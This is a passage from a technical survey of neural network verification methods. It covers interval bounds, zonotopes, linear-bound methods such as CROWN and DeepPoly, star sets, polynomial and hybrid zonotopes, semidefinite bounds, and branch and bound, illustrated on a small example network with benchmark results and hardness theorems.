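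The lower bound on y2 is worse than the one from IBP. Since y2 is a sum of two ReLU outputs, it cannot be negative, and IBP gives the exact lower bound of 0. But the lower edge of the parallelogram falls to λl = -1.5 at its left end, so the affine form for each hidden neuron includes negative values that ReLU cannot produce. An affine form cannot express the separate inequality that outputs are at least zero.

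Suppose both neurons use the same slope λ, between 0 and 0.5. The bounds are then y1 in [-(3 - λ), 3 - λ] and y2 in [-4λ, 6 - 2λ]. At λ = 0 these are the IBP bounds. Raising λ to 0.5 tightens three of the four endpoints but loosens the lower bound on y2 from 0 to -2. Above 0.5, all four endpoints become looser.

We can run both methods and intersect the results, which is sound because each range contains every possible output. This gives y1 in [-2.5, 2.5] and y2 in [0, 5], so both widths are 5, compared with true widths of 4. The table also gives the area of each method's set of output pairs. The zonotope is an octagon, and the intersection removes the part where y2 is negative.

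| Method | y1 | y2 | Area of the set of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | [-2, 2] | [0, 4] | 12 |
| IBP | [-3, 3] | [0, 6] | 36 |
| Zonotope | [-2.5, 2.5] | [-2, 5] | 30.5 |
| Zonotope and IBP | [-2.5, 2.5] | [0, 5] | 22.75 |

Intersecting earlier in the computation can help more. Suppose another layer applied ReLU to y2. Using only the zonotope's range of [-2, 5], the neuron would be unstable and ReLU would add a new noise symbol with coefficient 5/7. With the lower bound of 0 from IBP, the neuron is stable and its form passes through unchanged. *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (2022) applies this idea to every neuron, tightening its range with separately computed box bounds before choosing λ and μ. Whenever the box cuts off part of the zonotope, the result lies strictly inside the one DeepZ would give.

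### Tanh and sigmoid

The same construction works for smooth activations. For an activation φ on [l, u], take the slope of the chord, the straight line between the two ends of the graph:

m = (φ(u) - φ(l))/(u - l).

For an unstable ReLU neuron, this is u/(u - l) again. Next, find the smallest and largest values, e1 and e2, of the error φ(x) - mx. The output form is then

m·x + (e1 + e2)/2 + ((e2 - e1)/2)·ε_new.

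*Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2024) gives closed formulas for these errors. Because the error is smooth, its extreme values can occur only at l, at u, or at a point inside the interval where φ has slope m. The derivative of tanh is 1 - tanh², so for tanh these points are x = ±artanh(√(1 - m)). For the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(-x)), they are x = ±2·artanh(√(1 - 4m)). A program therefore needs to evaluate the error at no more than four points.

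For S-shaped activations such as tanh, DeepZ uses a flatter line than the chord, with the smaller of the activation's slopes at l and u. On [-1, 1], the chord of tanh has slope 0.762 and an error of up to ±0.082. The DeepZ line has slope 0.420 and an error of up to ±0.342, so its parallelogram has about four times the area. Koller and colleagues proved that the chord's parallelogram is never larger than DeepZ's for S-shaped activations.

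The chord version's smaller area again comes with a wider output range for the neuron. It gives [-0.843, 0.843], while DeepZ's slope gives the exact range, [-0.762, 0.762]. On the wider input range [-3, 3], the chord version gives [-1.43, 1.43], even though tanh stays between -1 and 1. As with ReLU, intersecting with the interval result removes these impossible values.

### AI2 and DeepZ

Before 2018, complete solvers such as Reluplex could prove properties of networks with a few hundred neurons. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) applied abstract interpretation instead and was the first sound analyser to handle convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image. It can use boxes, zonotopes or polyhedra, but analysis with polyhedra took several days even on the smallest networks tested.

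AI2 handled ReLU less directly than DeepZ. For each neuron, it cut the zonotope into a part with non-negative input and a part with negative input, set the neuron's value to zero in the negative part, and enclosed both parts in a new zonotope. Cutting a zonotope with a plane usually doesn't produce another zonotope, and neither does taking the union of two zonotopes, so both steps over-approximate the exact set.

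The tests used brightened images. For a chosen δ, every pixel brighter than 1 - δ could take any value from its original brightness up to 1, independently of the others. On one handwritten 8, with δ = 0.085, this affected 84 pixels and allowed more than 10^1154 different images in floating point. A single zonotope represents all of them exactly. Gehr and colleagues took ten images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and used six values of δ from 0.001 to 0.085, giving 60 properties per dataset.

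Zonotopes proved many properties that boxes could not. On an MNIST network with nine layers of 200 neurons, boxes proved 11 of the 60 properties and zonotopes proved 43. On the corresponding CIFAR-10 network, boxes proved 25 and zonotopes proved 35. The largest convolutional networks had 53,000 neurons. On the MNIST convolutional network, boxes proved nothing for δ of 0.025 or more, while zonotopes proved 80% of the properties at both 0.025 and 0.045. Each check took at most 1.5 minutes on the MNIST convolutional network and at most an hour on the CIFAR-10 one.

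AI2 could also represent a set as a union of up to 64 zonotopes. With this representation, it proved 57 of 60 properties on an MNIST network with six layers of 200 neurons, while Reluplex proved 3 with a limit of one hour per property. On the nine-layer network, AI2 proved 45 properties. Reluplex proved none but found counterexamples to some, which AI2 cannot do.

DeepZ, published later in 2018, handles ReLU in a single step, without AI2's cutting and joining. On a network of 610 neurons, Singh and colleagues found it much faster and more precise than AI2. It was also up to 2.5 times faster than Fast-Lin, which uses linear bounds, and equally precise. DeepZ accounts for floating-point rounding by storing each coefficient as a small interval and rounding its endpoints outwards.

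The main tests used the first 100 test images of each dataset and allowed every pixel to change by up to ε. On a convolutional MNIST network with 88,500 hidden neurons, DeepZ verified 97% of the properties at ε = 0.1, in 133 seconds on average. This network came from certified training with the method of Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, so the result doesn't apply to ordinary networks of the same size. Even with this training, the share verified on a network with 34,688 hidden neurons fell from 97% at ε = 0.1 to 79% at 0.2 and 37% at 0.3. On a CIFAR-10 network with 62,464 hidden neurons, DeepZ verified 50% at ε = 0.006.

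### Generator growth and order reduction

Every unstable ReLU neuron adds a generator, and later layers have to process all of them. An affine layer with n inputs and m outputs takes about mn multiplications for each generator, while IBP needs about 2mn in total. An ACAS Xu network starts with 5 generators and has six hidden layers of 50 neurons. If every neuron is unstable, the zonotope that enters the sixth layer has 255 generators, and that layer takes over 100 times as many multiplications as in IBP. In a deep network with equally wide layers, the total number of multiplications can grow with the square of the depth. Wider input sets also increase the running time, because they make more neurons unstable. Singh and colleagues observed this with DeepZ on ReLU networks. For tanh and sigmoid networks the running time hardly changed, because these activations add a generator for every neuron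 whose input varies at all.

Order reduction limits the growth in the number of generators by replacing several of them with a box. The order of a zonotope is its number of generators divided by its dimension. The box's radius in each coordinate is the sum of the absolute entries of the replaced generators in that coordinate. The box needs only one generator per coordinate. It contains every combination of the generators it replaces, so the result is sound.

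The range of each coordinate stays the same, because the reduction preserves the sums of absolute entries. The loss appears at the next affine layer, where terms that used to cancel no longer do. In the example network, the hidden layer's zonotope has generators (1, 1), (-0.5, 0.5), (0.75, 0) and (0, 0.75). If we replace the last three with a box of radius 1.25 in each coordinate, three generators remain. The range of y1 is still [-2.5, 2.5], but that of y2 grows from [-2, 5] to [-3, 6]. If we keep (-0.5, 0.5) and put (1, 1) into the box instead, the range of y2 stays at [-2, 5] but that of y1 grows to [-4.5, 4.5].

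Girard's 2005 method scores each generator by the sum of its absolute entries minus the largest absolute entry, then replaces the lowest-scoring generators with a box. Generators that are short or nearly parallel to an axis score low, and boxing them loses little precision. The scores in the example are 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, so the rule picks the better of the two reductions. However, it doesn't account for the following layers, whose weights determine which cancellations matter.

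Some methods limit the growth in other ways. *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (2021) concerns networks that repeat one layer until its output stops changing, so the number of steps is not fixed. It keeps the ReLU errors in a separate box added to the zonotope and turns them into generators only at the next affine map. Ladner and Althoff (2023), in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, shrink the network itself. For a given input set, many neurons have nearly the same output, such as sigmoid neurons close to 1 or neurons for neighbouring pixels. The method removes these neurons and adds the interval of their possible contributions to the next layer's bias, so a proof for the smaller network also holds for the original. In their tests, this cut the number of neurons to a fraction of the original while loosening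 the bounds only slightly, and verification time fell to a similar degree.

Reduction lowers the computation zonotopes need but does not tighten the ReLU step. Later work described bent sets more closely by adding constraints on the noise symbols or polynomial terms in them, and another line of work attached probabilities to the symbols.

### Zonotopes in training and control

Plain zonotopes are still in use. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) applies them to robustness over a whole input space rather than around one input. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) uses them to bound the error from storing a network's numbers at lower precision.

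They have also become part of training. IBP training penalises the worst combination of output bounds, while Koller and colleagues shrink the whole output zonotope. Their loss is

(1 - τ)·ℓ(c) + (τ/ε)·‖G‖/n,

where ℓ(c) is the ordinary loss at the centre of the output zonotope, ‖G‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared generator entries, and n is the number of outputs. The parameter τ sets the balance between accuracy and robustness. The generator term replaces the zonotope's volume, which is expensive to compute. A small output set reduces the effect of input changes and also makes the finished network easier to verify without splitting the input set.

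In control, a barrier certificate is a function that shows a system never moves from its initial states into unsafe ones. It must be positive on the unsafe states, at most zero on the initial states, and decreasing along the system's motion wherever it equals zero. Earlier methods trained a candidate network, checked it separately, and retrained it if the check failed. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) instead evaluates the three conditions over zonotopes during training, with a loss that penalises any bound that violates them. Because the bounds are sound, a loss of zero proves that the certificate is valid. If the loss stays above zero, the certificate may be wrong or the bounds may be too loose.

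Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Points to Sets*, use zonotopes while a controller is running. They test this on a quadrotor carrying a hanging load through a gate. A tanh network compresses the system's 16 state variables to 8 numbers, and three linear functions calculate safety scores from them. Since sensors give the state only approximately, the controller passes a zonotope of possible states through the network and uses the lowest value of each score. The quadrotor got through without a collision in all five trials, compared with one when the controller used only the estimated state and two when it subtracted a fixed safety margin. The difference between the score at the estimated state and the lowest score varied by up to a factor of 12 between the three functions, so no single margin suited them all.

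The zonotope gives guaranteed bounds on the scores for every state in the set, but safe flight also depends on how well a linear model predicts the 8 compressed numbers. Wu and colleagues measured prediction errors too large for their safety theorem to cover the physical system, so the evidence for safe flight comes from the five passages.

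## Backward linear bounds, richer sets and splitting, 2017 to 2026

A single zonotope pass adds excess at every unstable neuron because it puts a parallelogram around the bent ReLU graph and lets the error vary freely inside it. Since 2017, researchers have reduced this excess by bounding each neuron with two separate lines and tracing these back to the input, by using sets that follow the bend more closely, or by splitting the problem into parts with fewer unstable neurons.

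### Linear bounds traced back to the input

For an unstable neuron with input x in [l, u], the ReLU graph lies below the line that joins its two ends and above any line through the origin with slope α between 0 and 1:

αx ≤ max(0, x) ≤ u(x - l)/(u - l).

The edges of a zonotope's parallelogram must have the same slope, but these two lines can differ in slope. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, a method that uses such pairs of lines. For tanh and sigmoid, the lines are tangents and chords. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced the verifier DeepPoly, which uses the same lines as CROWN for ReLU.

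Both methods work backwards from an output written as a linear function of the last hidden layer. For an upper bound, they replace each neuron by its upper line if its coefficient is positive and by its lower line if its coefficient is negative. Neither replacement can lower the expression, so the result is still an upper bound. They then use the layer's weights to rewrite this result as a linear function of the previous layer, and repeat until only the network's inputs remain. For a lower bound, they use the opposite lines. They add the contributions that reach an input along different paths before taking any absolute values, so these contributions can cancel.

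The last step is to maximise a linear function over the input set. For a box, the centre-and-radius formula from IBP gives the exact maximum. Similar formulas exist for balls in other norms, and *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) applies them to networks that encode data for transmission.

In the example network, the hidden neurons receive a1 = x1 - x2 and a2 = x1 + x2, both between -3 and 3. The upper lines are 0.5·a1 + 1.5 and 0.5·a2 + 1.5. Since y1 = h1 - h2, its upper bound uses the upper line for h1 and the lower line for h2:

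y1 ≤ 0.5·a1 + 1.5 - α·a2 = (0.5 - α)·x1 - (0.5 + α)·x2 + 1.5.

Over the input rectangle, this is at most 2·|0.5 - α| + α + 2. By symmetry, the lower bound on y1 is the negative of this bound. For the other output, y2 ≤ x1 + 3 ≤ 5 and y2 ≥ 2α·x1 ≥ -4α.

CROWN and DeepPoly both choose a slope of 0 or 1, whichever leaves less area between the two lines. That area is never larger than the zonotope's parallelogram and equals it when u = -l. In this symmetric case the slopes 0 and 1 also tie, and the published rules break the tie differently. The example network happens to be such a case:

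| Lower slope α | y1 | y2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (CROWN's rule) | [-4, 4] | [-4, 5] |
| 0 (DeepPoly's rule) | [-3, 3] | [0, 5] |
| 0.5 (same ranges as the zonotope) | [-2.5, 2.5] | [-2, 5] |
| Best slope for each bound | [-2.5, 2.5] | [0, 5] |

With slope 1, the range of y1 is wider than IBP's. As with DeepZ, minimizing the relaxation's area at each neuron does not guarantee the tightest output bounds.

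The adaptive choice usually helped on larger networks. Zhang and colleagues compared CROWN with Fast-Lin, which gives both lines the slope u/(u - l), and measured the largest input change for which each method could certify an image. On a CIFAR-10 network with seven layers of 1,024 neurons, CROWN's average was 26% larger, at 0.00169 per pixel compared with 0.00134. CROWN took 17 seconds on one processor core, compared with 9 for Fast-Lin.

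Each neuron's lower line depends on the neuron's range [l, u], so each layer requires its own backward pass through all earlier layers. For m layers of n neurons, the time grows as m²n³. Both h ≥ 0 and h ≥ x are true, but DeepPoly keeps only one lower line per neuron because the number of constraints could otherwise grow too large during the analysis.

### Optimising the lower slopes

Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, so a program can adjust the slopes by gradient descent and stop at any time. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, developed this into a method now called α-CROWN. In the example, the upper bound on y1 is 3 - α up to α = 0.5 and 1 + 3α beyond it, so it is tightest at α = 0.5. The lower bound on y2 is tightest at α = 0. Each bound can use its own slopes, which gives the ranges in the last row of the table. They are the same ranges we found earlier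 by intersecting the zonotope and IBP results.

There is a close connection with linear programming. In 2017, Rüdiger Ehlers enclosed each unstable ReLU in the triangle given by

h ≥ 0, h ≥ x, h ≤ u(x - l)/(u - l).

A linear program can optimise an output over all these triangles together. Hadi Salman and colleagues showed in 2019 that the lower slopes correspond to the dual variables of this program, so with the neuron ranges fixed, the best slopes give exactly the linear program's bound. Xu and colleagues could sometimes get a tighter bound because they also optimised the slopes used to compute the neuron ranges. This can narrow the ranges and so shrink the triangles, which the usual linear program leaves fixed.

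Optimising the slopes does not remove the space between the triangle and the ReLU graph. In the example, the relaxation still allows y2 = 5, although the true maximum is 4.

### Star sets and constrained zonotopes

A star set consists of the points c + Vp whose parameters p satisfy the linear inequalities Cp ≤ d. It can represent any bounded convex polytope exactly. An affine layer changes only c and V, and an unstable ReLU adds one parameter and the three inequalities of its triangle relaxation. Hoang-Dung Tran and colleagues brought star sets to neural network verification in 2019 and implemented them in the tool NNV.

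In the example, the parameters are x1, x2, h1 and h2. The output ranges are [-2.5, 2.5] and [0, 5], the same as with optimised slopes, but the star set also describes which pairs of outputs can occur together. Its set of pairs has area 16, compared with 12 for the exact set and 22.75 for the intersection of the zonotope with the IBP box.

Reading a range off a zonotope takes only a sum of absolute values. A star set needs a linear program for each endpoint, but its range can be much tighter. In *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026) compared several tools on ACAS Xu, using the input set for a distant, slow intruder. The range of the "clear of conflict" score averaged 332 wide with star sets, 373 with α-CROWN and 5,242 with zonotopes. Star sets took 5.9 seconds per network, α-CROWN 3.1 and zonotopes 0.16.

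On random tanh networks, zonotopes instead gave tighter ranges than star sets. For 40 inputs and six layers of 64 neurons, the star-set ranges were 88% wider than those from the quadratic method described below, while the zonotope ranges were 29% wider. Star sets are exact for linear constraints, but how tightly they enclose a curved activation depends on the tool.

Constrained zonotopes represent the same sets as bounded star sets in a different form. Joseph Scott and colleagues introduced them in 2016 for state estimation and fault detection. A constrained zonotope consists of the points c + Gε for which every noise symbol in ε lies between -1 and 1 and Aε = b. The equations Aε = b can exclude impossible combinations of noise symbols that an ordinary zonotope allows.

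For example, the zonotope pass gave h1 = 0.75 + ε1 - 0.5·ε2 + 0.75·ε3, which ranges from -1.5 to 3. To impose h1 ≥ 0, we add a symbol ε5 and require

0.75 + ε1 - 0.5·ε2 + 0.75·ε3 = 1.5 + 1.5·ε5.

The right side covers only [0, 3], so the equation excludes negative values. A second equation of this kind imposes h1 ≥ a1. Together, the two equations cut the parallelogram down to the triangle. Doing the same for h2 gives the same output ranges and area of 16 as the star set.

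Exact ranges again require linear programs, but sound bounds can be found with less computation. Since Aε - b is zero throughout the set, we can add any multiple of it to an output before summing absolute coefficients. Adding multiples of the two equations for h1 ≥ 0 and h2 ≥ 0 turns y2 into 3 + 1.5·ε5 + 1.5·ε6, where ε6 is the corresponding symbol for h2. This proves y2 ≥ 0 without a solver. Good multiples tighten the bound, and the best ones give the same bound as the linear program.

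### Polynomial and hybrid zonotopes

Star sets and constrained zonotopes are convex, but the image of a convex set under ReLU may not be. Polynomial zonotopes can be non-convex because their points are polynomials in the noise symbols, such as 1 + ε1 + 0.5·ε1·ε2 + ε2². Matthias Althoff introduced them in 2013 for nonlinear systems. They represent affine and polynomial maps exactly, but ReLU still needs an approximation. In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023), Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri use closely related sets to analyse a controller together with the system it controls. They note that polynomial approximations overestimate the set less than linear ones but require more computation.

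For x between -3 and 3, the difference max(0, x) - x/2 - x²/6 always lies between 0 and 0.375. We can therefore write each hidden neuron as

h = x/2 + x²/6 + 0.1875 + 0.1875·ε_new.

The error coefficient is a quarter of the zonotope's 0.75. In the outputs, several squared terms cancel or combine:

y1 = -x2 - (2/3)·x1·x2 + 0.1875·(ε3 - ε4),

y2 = x1 + (x1² + x2²)/3 + 0.375 + 0.1875·(ε3 + ε4).

The ranges of these expressions are [-2.71, 2.71] for y1 and [-0.75, 4.42] for y2. The upper bound on y2 is tighter than the triangle's 5, but the range of y1 is wider than before. The quadratic fits the ReLU graph better overall but still allows some values that no input produces, such as h1 = 3.375. The polynomials here are simple enough to bound exactly, but exact bounding becomes NP-hard with many noise symbols, so tools compute looser bounds that are faster to obtain or split the set. The number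 of terms also grows quickly from layer to layer.

A hybrid zonotope removes the approximation. Trevor Bird and colleagues introduced it in 2021 by adding binary symbols, equal to -1 or 1, to a constrained zonotope. Each assignment of the binary symbols selects one constrained zonotope, possibly empty, and the hybrid zonotope is their union. One binary symbol s is enough for an unstable neuron with range [-3, 3]. Write its input as x = v - w and its output as h = v, with

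0 ≤ v ≤ 3(1 + s)/2, 0 ≤ w ≤ 3(1 - s)/2.

If s = 1, then w is zero and h = x. If s = -1, then v and h are both zero. The set therefore contains exactly the points on the ReLU graph, and using this construction for every neuron gives an exact representation of a whole ReLU network over a bounded input set.

In the example, two binary symbols give the four regions in which the network is affine, the exact ranges [-2, 2] and [0, 4], and the exact area of 12. The description grows in proportion to the number of neurons, but finding the largest output requires solving a mixed-integer program. With n binary symbols, the solver may have to examine all 2ⁿ combinations.

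### Treating neurons in pairs

The method in *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* lies between zonotopes and an exact search. It cuts the network into short pieces by making two copies of each intermediate vector, one for the piece on each side of the cut. It replaces the requirement that the copies be equal with a penalty on their difference, using an adjustable multiplier for each neuron. For any multipliers, the sum of the pieces' smallest values is a sound lower bound on the output. Gradient steps then adjust the multipliers to raise this bound.

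To minimise each piece, the method needs a set that contains the possible inputs to its ReLU layer. If the set is a box, the method can treat each neuron separately and check only zero and the endpoints of the neuron's range, but it loses the relations between neurons. A zonotope keeps these relations, but minimising each piece over it is as hard as verifying a two-layer network, which is NP-hard. The method therefore groups the neurons in pairs and projects the zonotope onto each pair. The minimum over a two-dimensional zonotope occurs at a corner, at a point where its boundary crosses an axis, or at the origin, and a program can list these points quickly.

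The hidden layer in the example has only one pair. The corners (3, 1) and (1, 3) give y1 = 2 and y1 = -2, and both give y2 = 4. No other candidate gives a value outside [-2, 2] or [0, 4], so both ranges are exact. In larger networks, the method loses the relations between different pairs and some precision in the zonotope that supplies the pairs.

On a small convolutional MNIST network with pixel changes of up to 0.12, the decomposition with pairs of neurons verified 52.6% of the images, compared with 16.6% for the same kind of decomposition with boxes and 15.8% for CROWN. On a network with five layers of 100 neurons and changes of up to 0.026, the shares were 28.5%, 19.8% and 16.0%, in the same order.

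### Quadratic constraints and semidefinite bounds

Three conditions describe the ReLU graph exactly:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ x, h(x - h) ≥ 0.

The first two make h(x - h) zero or negative, so the third forces it to be zero. Then h is either 0 or x, and the inequalities make it the larger of the two.

Optimising over many such conditions at once is difficult. A semidefinite program restricts the search to proofs of a fixed form. To show that an output y never exceeds B, it multiplies each condition by a non-negative number, subtracts the sum from B - y, and checks that the remaining quadratic expression is non-negative for all real values of its variables. Solvers can enforce this as a condition on a matrix while choosing the multipliers and minimising B.

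The example shows how products can help. The conditions give h1² = h1·a1 and h2² = h2·a2. Adding these and rewriting them in terms of the outputs yields

(y2 - x1)² + (y1 + x2)² = x1² + x2².

The right side is at most 5, so y2 is at most 2 + √5, or about 4.24, compared with 5 from the triangles. The equation alone bounds y1 only by 1 + √5, or about 3.24. A semidefinite program can lower the bound on y1 to about 2.36, compared with 2.5 from the triangles, by giving each neuron's condition its own multiplier and including the linear conditions h2 ≥ 0 and h2 ≥ a2 and the input limits x1² ≤ 4 and x2² ≤ 1. More conditions, such as known ranges for the hidden neurons, can only tighten the semidefinite bound.

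Khalife and colleagues added conditions that each link as many as ten neurons. They also enclosed each hidden layer in a polytope, computed with the same kind of program, to tighten the ranges for the next layer. On the ACAS Xu test above, where star sets gave a width of 332, the exact conditions for single neurons gave 182. The links reduced this to 128 and the polytopes to 93. A single bound then took 258 seconds of solver time, not counting the time to compute the polytopes, and each network needs ten bounds. When α-CROWN, a faster method, used the tighter neuron ranges, its output ranges became about 33% narrower.

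Tanh has no exact quadratic description, so the quadratic method fits candidate inequalities to sample points and then proves that they hold over the whole range from -20 to 20. Its bounds were tighter than those from zonotopes and star sets for all 27 network sizes tested, but α-CROWN gave tighter bounds on many networks with only 16 neurons per layer. For the largest size, the quadratic method took 378 seconds, compared with 22 for α-CROWN and 0.12 for zonotopes. It does not yet account for floating-point errors during verification.

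### Splitting the input or the neurons

We can also divide the input set, bound the output on each part, and take the union of the resulting ranges. This is sound because every input lies in at least one part. Splitting can tighten the result because smaller input sets give narrower neuron ranges, and some neurons stop being unstable.

Splitting the example at x1 = 0 gives both hidden neurons an input range of [-1, 3] when x1 is non-negative and [-3, 1] when it is non-positive. The table lists y1 first, then y2.

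| Part | IBP | Zonotope | Optimised slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 ≥ 0 | [-3, 3], [0, 6] | [-2.25, 2.25], [0, 4.5] | [-2.25, 2.25], [0, 4.5] |
| x1 ≤ 0 | [-1, 1], [0, 2] | [-1.25, 1.25], [-1, 1.5] | [-1, 1], [0, 1.5] |
| Union | [-3, 3], [0, 6] | [-2.25, 2.25], [-1, 4.5] | [-2.25, 2.25], [0, 4.5] |
| No split | [-3, 3], [0, 6] | [-2.5, 2.5], [-2, 5] | [-2.5, 2.5], [0, 5] |

One split halves the excess in both outputs when the slopes are optimised. Both neurons are still unstable in both parts, but the largest vertical gap between the upper line and the ReLU graph falls from 1.5 to 0.75. The split does not improve the IBP bounds, because both hidden neurons can still reach 3 when x1 is non-negative.

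Trapiello and colleagues halve the input whose noise symbols most strongly affect the output. For y2 in the example, the symbol for x1 has coefficient 2 and the symbol for x2 has cancelled, so this rule selects x1. The coefficients of the error symbols indicate how much of the computed range may be excess.

Splitting also helps with input sets that are hard to approximate as a whole. When an image rotates by an unknown angle, a single approximation covering all the angles is too loose. In 2019, Singh and colleagues divided the range of angles into small intervals and used DeepPoly on each, which gave the first proofs of robustness to such rotations.

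A ReLU network can also be split on the sign of an unstable neuron's input, which makes the neuron exactly linear in each part. In the example, if a1 ≥ 0, then h1 = a1. Since h2 ≥ a2, y1 is at most a1 - a2 = -2·x2 ≤ 2. If a1 ≤ 0, then h1 = 0 and y1 cannot be positive. One split gives the exact upper bound of 2 on y1. The lower bound on y1 is still -2.4 and the upper bound on y2 is 4.8, even after recomputing the range of a2 in each part. Splitting on the second neuron as well gives the four affine regions and makes all the bounds exact.

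The condition a1 ≥ 0 cuts the input rectangle diagonally, so the bound computation has to use it explicitly. For any β ≥ 0, this condition implies a2 ≥ a2 - β·a1. With β = 1, the right side is 2·x2, which is at least -2, so the lower bound on a2 rises from -3 to -2. The β-CROWN method puts such multipliers into the backward pass and optimises them together with the slopes. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that this avoids a separate linear program for each part and lets a graphics processor bound thousands of parts in parallel.

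Zonotopes and star sets can be split at the ReLU layers too. *Reachable Sets of Classifiers and Regression Models* (Kopetzki and Günnemann, 2020) divides a layer's zonotope according to the signs of its coordinates and encloses each piece in a smaller zonotope, which keeps the directions of the original generators but shortens them where possible. Every layer can divide the pieces again, so the method can optionally limit their number. Star sets can represent each piece exactly, so splitting them at every unstable neuron gives the exact reachable set as a union of star sets.

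### Branch and bound

Branch and bound splits the input set only where it can't otherwise decide whether a property holds. Suppose the property holds when a given output margin is positive for every input in the set. The verifier computes a lower bound on the margin over the set. If the bound is positive, the property holds, and if an attack finds an input with a negative margin, the property fails. Otherwise the verifier splits the set and repeats the procedure on each part, dropping every part whose bound is positive. A common rule is to estimate how much splitting on each unstable neuron would improve the bound, then split on the neuron with the largest estimated improvement.

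Splitting the input set can also help prove properties that require at least one of several inequalities to hold. ACAS Xu properties 3 and 4 require that "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score, so at least one other score must be no higher. That score may differ between inputs, so there may be no single inequality that holds over the whole set. After splitting, each part can be proved with a different inequality. Khalife and colleagues verified both properties with semidefinite bounds for all the networks to which the properties apply. They note that neuron ranges that are slow to compute can be computed once for the whole set and remain valid in every part, because each part is a subset.

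Splitting neurons can produce a part that contains no inputs. For instance, if one neuron receives x1 and another receives x1 - 1, no input makes the first negative and the second positive. Xu and colleagues showed that a fast linear-bound method may not detect this and can return a negative bound for an empty part even when no neurons are left to split, so the search never reaches a verdict. They used linear programs to check such cases and kept the fast bounds for everything else. Their verifier was about 30 times as fast as a basic version that used linear programs throughout, and up to 3 times as fast as the best complete verifiers at the time.

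In some tests, combining fast bounds with many splits has verified more images than a single tighter pass. On the convolutional MNIST network, β-CROWN with branch and bound verified 72.7% of the images, compared with 59.8% for PRIMA, which constrains groups of neurons but does not split, and 52.6% for the method based on pairs of neurons. On the network with five layers of 100 neurons, β-CROWN verified 69.9%, PRIMA 51.0% and the pairs method 28.5%.

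Splitting on n unstable neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ parts, one for each combination of signs, and the verifier may have to examine a large share of them when the true margin is close to zero. If the verifier splits the inputs instead, the number of parts depends on the number of inputs. Halving each of the five ACAS Xu inputs once gives 32 parts, while halving each of an MNIST image's 784 pixels gives about 10²³⁶. Input splitting is therefore mainly useful for networks with few inputs. Because verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, no known method avoids exponential growth on every network.

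The table compares the sets and bounds without splitting. The last column gives y1 first and y2 second for the example network.

| Set or bound | What is exact | Cost | Main source of excess | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box (IBP) | ReLU on a single interval | About two network evaluations | Lost relations between neurons | [-3, 3], [0, 6] |
| Zonotope | Affine maps | One new generator per unstable neuron | Parallelogram around ReLU | [-2.5, 2.5], [-2, 5] |
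| Linear bounds, optimised slopes | Affine maps | Repeated backward passes | Gap between the two lines | [-2.5, 2.5], [0, 5] |
| Star set or constrained zonotope | Affine maps and linear constraints | A linear program per endpoint | Triangle around ReLU | [-2.5, 2.5], [0, 5] |
| Polynomial zonotope | Affine and polynomial maps | Many terms; exact ranges are NP-hard | Polynomial approximation of ReLU | [-2.71, 2.71], [-0.75, 4.42] |
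| Quadratic constraints | Each neuron's ReLU graph | A semidefinite program per endpoint | Relaxed products of variables | [-2.36, 2.36], [0, 4.24] |
| Hybrid zonotope | Whole ReLU networks | A mixed-integer program, exponential at worst | None if the solver finishes | [-2, 2], [0, 4] |

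## What has been proved about tightness, 2017 to 2026

The fast methods described so far leave some excess, and the exact ones can take exponential time. Theorems published since 2017 show that part of this trade-off is unavoidable, and that the excess depends on both the function a network represents and how the network computes it.

### Why exact bounds are hard to compute

For a fixed on-off pattern of the ReLU neurons, a linear program can find a counterexample or rule one out. The full problem is hard because there are so many patterns.

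Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because, given the right pattern of active and inactive neurons, one linear program can confirm that a counterexample exists. It is NP-hard because the neurons can encode true-or-false choices. The standard problem of this type is 3SAT, which is to find truth values that satisfy every clause in a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C".

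*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) gives a reduction that also covers approximate answers. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, and "not x" becomes 1 - x. It passes each value through a steep step that rises between 0.6 and 0.7. Since x and 1 - x cannot both exceed 0.6, no variable can count as both true and false. Without this step, adding the three values in each clause would not work, because setting every input to 0.5 would give every clause a total of 1.5 even if the formula cannot be satisfied. Further steps test whether each clause contains a true value, and then whether all clauses do.

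For any δ below 1/2, Wang and colleagues can choose the last step so that the network's maximum is above 1/2 + δ if the formula has a solution and at most 1/2 - δ if it has none. Estimating the maximum to within δ would therefore solve 3SAT. With δ = 1/2 the task is trivial, because the outputs lie between 0 and 1, so the guess 1/2 is always within 1/2 of the maximum.

The same gap limits sound bounds. Suppose a polynomial-time method guaranteed an upper bound with excess at most e, for some fixed e below 1. Taking δ = e/2, the bound would be above (1 + e)/2 for a formula with a solution and at most (1 + e)/2 for one without, so the method would decide whether a formula has a solution. Unless P = NP, then, no polynomial-time method can guarantee such an excess for every network of this type, although the bound 1 requires no computation.

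These results concern the worst case. Katz and colleagues found that their solver could ignore many neurons in the ACAS Xu networks, which reduced the search by an order of magnitude or more.

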